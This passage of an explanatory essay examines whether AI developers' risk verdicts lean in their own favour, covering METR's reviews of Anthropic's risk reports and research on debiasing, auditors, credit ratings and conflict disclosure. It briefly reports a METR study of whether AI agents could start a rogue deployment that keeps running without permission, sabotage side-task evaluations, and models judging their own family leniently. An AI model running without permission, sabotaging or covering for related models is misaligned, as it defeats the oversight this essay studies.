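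METR also disputed that the survey supported the verdict. A model doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous in this way. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dramatically.

In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's verdict if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because there had been no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field.

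### Employees as judges of their own speed

A staff survey is itself a self-assessment. The employees were judging their own company's product, mainly by how much it helped with their own work, and had to decide for themselves what counted as a modest improvement to the tools.

METR doubted that people could answer such questions accurately, based on its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. A commenter in *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cited this research as showing that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR (2026) warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

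This kind of overestimate would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous, because a model that greatly speeds up research is closer to the threshold, but the wording and the follow-up conversations probably made the model look safer. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the survey is better evidence of poor measurement than of bias in Anthropic's favour.

More recent figures from Anthropic's staff are even harder to interpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal October polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Researchers who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run.

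Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures could be compatible. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of this assessment. AI models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

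speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at about ten, though she considers it very uncertain. The employees' answer of 12 may be less inflated than it looks.

### A verdict close to the threshold

By the summer of 2026, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor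 of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

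This is the strongest evidence in METR's reviews that a published verdict leaned in Anthropic's favour. It looks more like selective reporting than unnoticed bias, because Anthropic had acknowledged the uncertainty in private and left it out of the public version. However, the public statement matched the company's best estimate, and a shorter public text often leaves out some of the doubts in a longer private one.

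Later evidence made the doubt more important. Most of the METR team that investigated Anthropic's progress thought that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check this judgement properly. Anthropic redacted it because the details could help other developers speed up. Cotra, who hasn't seen the redacted evidence either, believes that the company has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic told potential investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

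Outsiders had also misjudged how much AI R&D was speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which was closer to METR's eventual estimate than some of its independent critics had come.

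Anthropic also raised some of its own risk ratings in the August report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models acting against its wishes from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering that a gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The earlier rating had therefore been too favourable, but Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself.

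### What outsiders found at other companies

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with access only to published material. One of his examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is Google DeepMind's verdict that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in biology and related fields. The company published scores from six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores or say what result would have changed its verdict. Anthropic once wrote that a biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. It later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier warning.

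Stein-Perlman also found cases in which other researchers got much higher scores from a model than its developer had. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised a model's success rate from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but the tests Meta had used to rule out danger couldn't do so.

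He admits that he picked these examples, so they can't show how common the problem is. In all of them, the developer's weaker testing made its model look safer. That fits self-serving bias, but carelessness would have had the same effect.

Developers addressed part of his criticism in later reports, though it isn't clear that he caused the change. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with human experts on the RNA test, and OpenAI published its indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic has still not specified what result would have changed its verdict on biological weapons.

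METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a less direct check, because it assesses the industry as a whole and can't be used to grade any one company's claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

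METR disclosed the concessions it made to the companies. Any of them could have left the project partway through without the public learning of it. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said its work depends on good relationships with developers. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices probably made the published account more favourable to the companies. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026.

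### Whether the faults lean one way

Most of the faults METR found had made Anthropic's models look safer than the evidence justified. None of the 12 faults listed in the final review of the pilot report was an exaggeration of the danger. But METR was looking for weaknesses in an argument that the models were safe, and an overlooked reason for reassurance would not count as one, so a careful reviewer would probably produce a one-sided list even for an impartial report. The exaggerated result on secret side tasks came to light because Anthropic mentioned it.

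METR's agreement with the verdicts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A developer that called every model safe would have agreed with METR about Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, because METR thought the risk from all of them was low. Verdicts on models near a threshold are a better test. METR's reviews include one clear case, the summer 2026 verdict on AI research, where METR thought Anthropic might have been on the wrong side of the threshold. The example of the German banks suggests that developers would be biased toward favorable verdicts in such borderline cases, but one case, with an indicator at 1.97 and a threshold at 2, is not enough to establish this.

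One outside review also supports the view that the science is simply immature. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026, and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic had turned to a staff survey because its own tests had become too easy, and METR's tests had the same problem.

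### Who agrees to a review

Anthropic took part in these reviews voluntarily. Developers with the most to hide may decline, just as companies with the most to hide may not report their own violations to the EPA. If so, reports that no outsider has examined could have worse faults than Anthropic's. Even at Anthropic, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when it came out.

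The terms of review also varied. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the February section on automated research, but didn't. A veto would have been hard to hide because Anthropic let METR talk publicly about the work from the start. Anthropic also had a veto over a review of the August report's section on models acting against the company's wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that this review was relatively light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the developer's account can find gaps in the argument but can't discover evidence that the developer overlooked or left out.

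Anthropic also published a review by Claude for the same section. A weakness of this review is that models tend to be lenient when judging their own actions and may extend that leniency to other models in their family.

A better test would start with a random sample of verdicts from every developer, including those that have never invited a reviewer. People with no stake in the outcome would see the developer's evidence but not its conclusion, and give their own verdicts. Researchers could then count how often the developer had been more lenient and how often it had been stricter. None of the reviews described here works this way. METR read Anthropic's conclusion along with the evidence when it reviewed the risk reports, and this may have moved its judgement closer to the company's.

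## What improves the judgement of someone with a stake

Outside reviews of developers' verdicts are voluntary and uncommon, so the companies' own staff do most of the judging. Psychologists have tested several ways to make people with a stake judge more accurately. Warning them about bias or asking them to be honest does little. Fixing the criteria in advance or making them argue against their own side works better. But most of the evidence comes from students, and the best-known exercise failed when researchers tried it on practising lawyers.

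### Warnings, reminders and money

A warning about bias helps only people who think it applies to them, and most people don't. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The mean rating was 5.3 for themselves and 6.8 for the average American. Another group thought they were less biased than their classmates, but no less prone to procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people readily notice in themselves.

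In a second experiment, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 came out better than the average Stanford student. They then read that most people overrate themselves. Only 19 of the 79 said that an accurate measurement would be less flattering than their own ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. If about half of the 91 really were above average, at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and at least 15 of those did not admit it. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites later studies that found the same blind spot, even in children.

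Reminding people to be neutral doesn't seem to help much either. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case and then predicted the result. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Half of the students who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with a fifth of those on the other side. In two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a message asking them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the sides was 26 percentage points among students who read the message and 31 among those who didn't. The 26-point gap had a margin of error of 26 points, so the message may have had an effect too small to detect.

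Larger payments for accuracy don't appear to remove the bias. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students €100 for correctly predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case, and the students still favoured the side they had worked for.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that awareness training helped people give up a belief after they learned that the study behind it was invented, but those people had no stake in the belief. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a course on bias or a reminder in the testing guidelines. Either would be cheap, but staff might come away thinking that the problem lies with other companies.

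### Signing an honesty pledge first

Another simple idea is to have people sign an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that this made people more honest. In their largest experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the practice.

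In 2020 the same five authors and two colleagues reported that they hadn't found the effect in six new experiments. The largest, which directly repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, had 1,235 participants. A year later, the researchers who write the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Bazerman is also one of the main researchers on bias in auditors, but the experiments on auditors used different data.

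A developer could ask its executives to sign such a pledge before they read a risk report. Even if signing first did make people more honest, a tester could sincerely believe a biased verdict and sign with a clear conscience.

### Considering the opposite

A more promising approach is to give people a specific mental task. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. In one of their two experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts them. Telling participants to weigh the evidence impartially had no effect on this bias, but it disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite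 result.

This question targets the double standard Gilovich described, but it may not improve every judgement. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider an alternative may simply split the difference between the two possibilities, or become less certain and move to the middle. That helps if their original judgement was too extreme, but it would make an accurate one worse.

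The effect can also be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique on people whose ratings of a supplier were too high because of a high earlier score. The technique lowered some ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no clear effect on others. Even the larger effects would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test.

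Testers at an AI developer who get a reassuring score could ask whether they would have trusted the same test if the score had been alarming. They could also check reassuring and alarming results equally carefully. In its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic could have followed up with the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers as well as the five who didn't.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

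Babcock and colleagues adapted this idea to their lawsuit experiment. After reading the file, about half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they guessed the judge's award. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and average legal costs fell by half.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) repeated the exercise with 468 law students at 12 American universities. The students predicted the award and, separately, said what settlement would be fair. The table shows how far the plaintiffs' average figure exceeded the defendants', as a share of the judge's award.

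| Experiment and question | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues: predicted award | 71% | 15% |
| Stark and Milyavsky: predicted award | 18% | −7% |
| Stark and Milyavsky: fair settlement | 36% | 34% |

Making the list seems to have removed the bias from students' predictions, but it hardly changed their views of what was fair. In the replication, the gap in predictions fell by about $11,200, with a standard error of roughly $6,200, so the drop could be due to chance.

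The original experiment may have found a stronger effect because its instructions also told students that plaintiffs typically named figures $20,000 higher than defendants did. Some students may have just adjusted their guesses. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they thought was too suggestive. But Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias made no difference, so the list itself probably caused some of the effect. Among other differences, students in the replication acted as lawyers rather than as the parties themselves, and they worked online without supervision.

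The most discouraging result is that lawyers with real cases were no less confident after giving reasons they might fail. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they wanted in an open case and their chance of achieving it. Before giving an estimate, 212 of them had to say why they might fail. Confidence averaged 64.3% in both groups, but only 57% of all the lawyers reached their goal. Eighteen of the 212 gave no reason, and only about 3% of the rest began with a reason to do with the lawyers, such as their own skill or preparation.

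Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist the exercise more when they are deeply invested in a real case. If so, it may work less well for a developer's staff than for students, but it could still be worth trying because it takes so little effort. The people who draft a risk report would themselves list ways their verdict could be wrong. At Anthropic, a separate internal team has done some of this criticism. Stark and Milyavsky's results suggest that it would also help to ask the drafters what an impartial reviewer would conclude, in addition to whether they think the risk is acceptable.

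### Having to justify a judgement

People who expect to explain a judgement may think harder about it, or they may just look for reasons their audience will accept. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under certain conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, because those who have already made up their minds tend to defend their position. They must also not know what the audience thinks, because people who know what it wants tend to move towards it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and ask how people reached the judgement, not just what they concluded.

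In 2002 Constantine Sedikides and colleagues tested how accountability affects self-grading by having participants write an essay and grade it themselves. Those who expected to defend their grades to someone else gave themselves lower ones, apparently because they thought more about their weaknesses. A lower grade isn't necessarily more accurate, but accountability seems to reduce people's tendency to flatter themselves.

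In a less encouraging experiment, Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, asked 149 senior auditors to judge whether a company's revenue forecast was reasonable. They could read as many of 14 pieces of evidence as they liked, and each title suggested whether the evidence would support the forecast. Some learned that their firm was worried about costly investigations, which gave them a reason to accept the forecast. The others learned that it was worried about auditors who believe clients too easily, which gave them a reason to reject it.

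Some auditors also learned that they would have to justify their process under the auditing standards. Zhou found no sign that this reduced the influence of the firm's wishes on which evidence they chose or how they interpreted it. Zhou had expected it not to help with interpretation, because the standards are vague about how to evaluate evidence and auditors can use them to defend the conclusion they prefer. But each combination of conditions had only about 25 auditors, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

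Accountability can even backfire. Zhou cites a 2003 study in which auditors had to assess the quality of a client's accounting method for a discussion with the client's audit committee. This requirement increased the influence of the auditors' incentives on their decision whether to accept the method the client preferred.

Zhou had more success drawing auditors' attention to what they found satisfying in the work itself. These auditors looked at relatively more evidence against the conclusion their firm favoured, and were less inclined to interpret it as support for that conclusion. This is only one experiment, but a developer could easily try something similar in its training for testers.

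Testers at a developer usually know that their executives hope to release the model, so one of Lerner and Tetlock's main conditions is not met. The developer could partly make up for this by telling testers, before they begin, that they will have to defend their methods to colleagues who have no role in the launch and have not seen the results. But if the thresholds are vague, testers may be able to justify almost any verdict, much as the auditors could.

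### Explicit criteria

The best evidence for setting clear criteria comes from the experiments described earlier, in which people given a specific standard inflated their self-ratings less or not at all. In a press release from Iowa State University, the psychologist Zlatan Krizan recommends that employers use specific criteria when they evaluate staff.

A written record of the criteria also helps. After the cases ended, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked the lawyers whether they had achieved their minimum goals, without reminding them what those goals were. About 66% said yes, although only 57% had. Two thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. The researchers could check the lawyers' answers only because they had recorded the original goals.

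A stricter approach is to split a judgement into parts and combine them with a formula. Spamann describes a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer in which people estimated the probabilities needed for a Bayesian calculation, which updates a belief using new evidence. They then saw the result, and this eliminated the bias towards their own side.

A safety team could do something similar. Suppose its members think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. They also think that a dangerous model would score as low as this one did 30% of the time, and that a safe model would do so 90% of the time. The probability that the model is dangerous despite its low score is then:

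(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

A team that wanted to report a lower risk would have to change one of the three estimates, and colleagues could challenge the change. But the formula can't correct a bad estimate. If a dangerous model would actually score this low 60% of the time, because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, the risk would be about 14%.

Explicit, precise criteria can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gave up its fixed tests partly because they could miss new dangers. As a compromise, testers could choose new tests for each model but have to write down their choices before they see any results. They would record how many attempts the model gets, how they will count unfinished attempts and what result would change their verdict. Committing to one analysis in advance can make false reassurance much less likely, as the earlier example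 with five possible analyses showed.

### Practice with feedback

People may also learn to judge themselves better if they find out how accurate they were. In 2010 Traci Sitzmann and colleagues pooled studies of students and trainees and found that self-assessments matched measured learning more closely in courses that gave feedback. A closer match doesn't prove that people became less generous to themselves, but León and colleagues' review found that students who received feedback overestimated their marks less.

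Short training can improve reasoning in general. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an online course in which people answer three questions designed to mislead them, then receive the correct answers and an explanation of each mistake. The course improved their performance on a test of careful thinking, but they had no stake in the answers, so it is unclear whether such training would reduce self-serving bias.

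Experience alone isn't enough to improve judgement. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were as overconfident as those with less, even though lawyers eventually learn how their cases end. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a study of Dutch criminal lawyers in which those who handled more cases a year in one field judged their chances better, so it may help to see many similar cases in a short time. Self-serving bias can also distort what people learn from feedback. Babcock and colleagues point out that someone who keeps doing worse in court than expected can blame unfair judges, and it would probably take many such results before that person doubted their own judgement.

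A small bias is hard to detect even for someone who looks at the results fairly. The lawyers overestimated their chances by 7.5 percentage points on average. If *n* is the number of cases, the standard error of a success rate of 57% is:

√(0.57 × 0.43 / *n*)

The bias would equal two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 175 cases. A developer that reached five major verdicts a year would need 35 years to collect that many, even if it always found out whether it had been right.

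Developers can get faster feedback on smaller questions. Before an outside evaluator tests a model, for example, the company's testers could write down the score they expect. They could also predict whether users will get around the model's filters within a month of release. If their predictions were repeatedly too reassuring, they would have reason to be more cautious in their verdicts. Accurate predictions would be less informative, because people who are good at predicting test scores may still be wrong about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

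### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how good the evidence is that they reduce bias, with the best supported first.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Needs feedback on past verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit criteria set in advance | Strong for self-ratings, untested for safety verdicts | No |
| Considering the opposite or listing weaknesses | Moderate for students, but one test on practising lawyers failed | No |
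| Practice with feedback | Moderate for students, weak for professionals | Yes, on many similar judgements |
| Accountability | Mixed: depends on the audience and the standards | No |
| Separate probability estimates | Limited: one study | Partly, to check the estimates |
| Focusing on the satisfaction of the work | Limited: one experiment with auditors | No |
| Payment for accuracy | Poor: several experiments found no clear benefit | No |
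| Warnings and reminders | Poor: little or no benefit for people with a side | No |
| Signing a pledge first | None: the main study was retracted and replications failed | No |

Practice is the remedy developers are least able to use, because they rarely find out whether a verdict was right, especially on biological weapons. The two best-supported remedies don't need such feedback, so a developer could adopt both now. It would struggle, though, to measure how much they improved its verdicts.

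## What changes when someone else does the judging

Training and better procedures leave the same person judging. Other remedies change who judges or who pays the judge, or decide part of the judgement before the results are in. The best evidence comes from a large experiment in India, where pollution auditors became much more accurate once factories could no longer choose or pay them and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier, but in several experiments it made advice worse.

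### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

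Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They followed 473 factories for two years. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
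- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. A report just below the limit keeps the factory out of trouble and attracts less attention than a very low one.

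The new system prevented most of the false reports. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from a more honest group of firms signing up. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

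About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' emissions again. Factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old one. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened a factory with closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. More accurate reports changed what factories did only where a bad report had serious consequences.

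### Which part of the package worked

The new system introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors might have become honest just because engineers were checking them, even if the factories had still paid them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract more work if they weren't assigned at random.

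Some separate evidence supports two of the parts. When auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution they reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old one. Nothing else obvious changed at the same time, though something less obvious could have. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that engineers could turn up there too. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative.

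The experiment is better evidence of deliberate misreporting than of unnoticed bias. Duflo and colleagues present it partly as a test of Bazerman and colleagues' argument that auditors can't stay impartial when they are closely involved with their clients. But an auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows the figure is invented. This may be why paying for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but did little in the laboratory, where most people already believed their answers.

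Repeat measurements would also expose a sincere bias, because the engineers can compare the numbers without knowing why they differ. But this works only for things that can be measured, so it could check a developer's scores but not a verdict such as the one on CB-2.

### Who pays the rating agency

Gujarat's auditors had always been outsiders, so hiring an outsider is clearly not enough. Who pays the fee can matter even when no one fabricates data. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are an example. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970.

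*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

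Some of the rise in ratings may have corrected ratings that were too harsh. A company that pays an agency may share more private information with it, and agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults after the change, relative to agencies paid by investors. But this would not easily explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the most at stake, unless their issuers also had the most private information to share.

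Later evidence from inside one agency points to bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of ratings for the kind of bundled debt at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted which investments the agency would later downgrade. The agency, like the German banks, had staff who could see the risk.

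Having investors pay instead creates a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited their client's investments. This bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating. Forensic experts likewise favoured whichever side they thought had hired them, so a neutral payer has to be someone with no stake in the result.

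It may be hard to find someone to pay for AI safety evaluations who has no stake in the results. All developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random, which would stop any one developer from rewarding a lenient verdict. But the evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, and might hesitate to reach conclusions that would shrink it.

### Disclosing the conflict

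Regulators often allow advisers to have a conflict of interest but require them to disclose it, so that their audience can discount the advice. This works only if the audience knows how much to discount it and the advisers don't respond by exaggerating more.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment by Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore that tested both conditions. The participants were 147 students, who acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins from a short distance for about ten seconds and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

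| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the increase, and their guesses became less accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may be trying to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

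One flaw in the coin experiment is that nearly everyone underestimated how much was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought people closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people and real house prices, which participants estimated more accurately. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average when nobody disclosed this incentive and $255,000 when they had to disclose it themselves. In a replication, disclosure again made the advice more biased. Its effect on the people receiving the advice was unclear in the replication alone, but the researcher combined both studies and found that those people earned less with disclosure.

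In the coin experiment, the advisers' private estimates suggest that most of the exaggeration was deliberate. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested much higher values than those paid for accuracy, but their private estimates were only about $1 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show how disclosure affects someone who sincerely believes a biased verdict. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, by contrast, the private valuations differed about as much as the public advice.

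People may also be unable to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still moved towards the suggested number, and the warning made no significant difference.

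Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein (2014), *Nothing to Declare*, advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. When advisers could not avoid profiting from high guesses, disclosure backfired again. The average advice was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Of those who had to disclose their choice, 33% chose payment for high guesses, compared with 63% of the others. Average advice was then 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 without it, and the share of people advised who got the right answer was 35% with disclosure and 14% without it.

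The effect of disclosing a conflict of interest may also depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first. Among non-experts playing an adviser, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

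Even a well-understood disclosure can put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which disclosure could make people trust advice less but feel more obliged to follow it, to avoid letting the adviser down. Reputation may not solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) found that advisers' concern for their reputation curbed biased advice, but only until disclosure was introduced.

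A frontier developer can't avoid a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, and everyone already knows about that conflict. Disclosure would probably do more good among outside reviewers, who can refuse a developer's money or shares.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can also limit their own freedom by registering a study, which means publicly recording what they will measure before they have the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had registered, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

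Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, they could have reported nearly half of the trials as successes, not far short of the earlier rate. Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the change, because almost all trials of this size get published. Tougher comparisons don't explain it either, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

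Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

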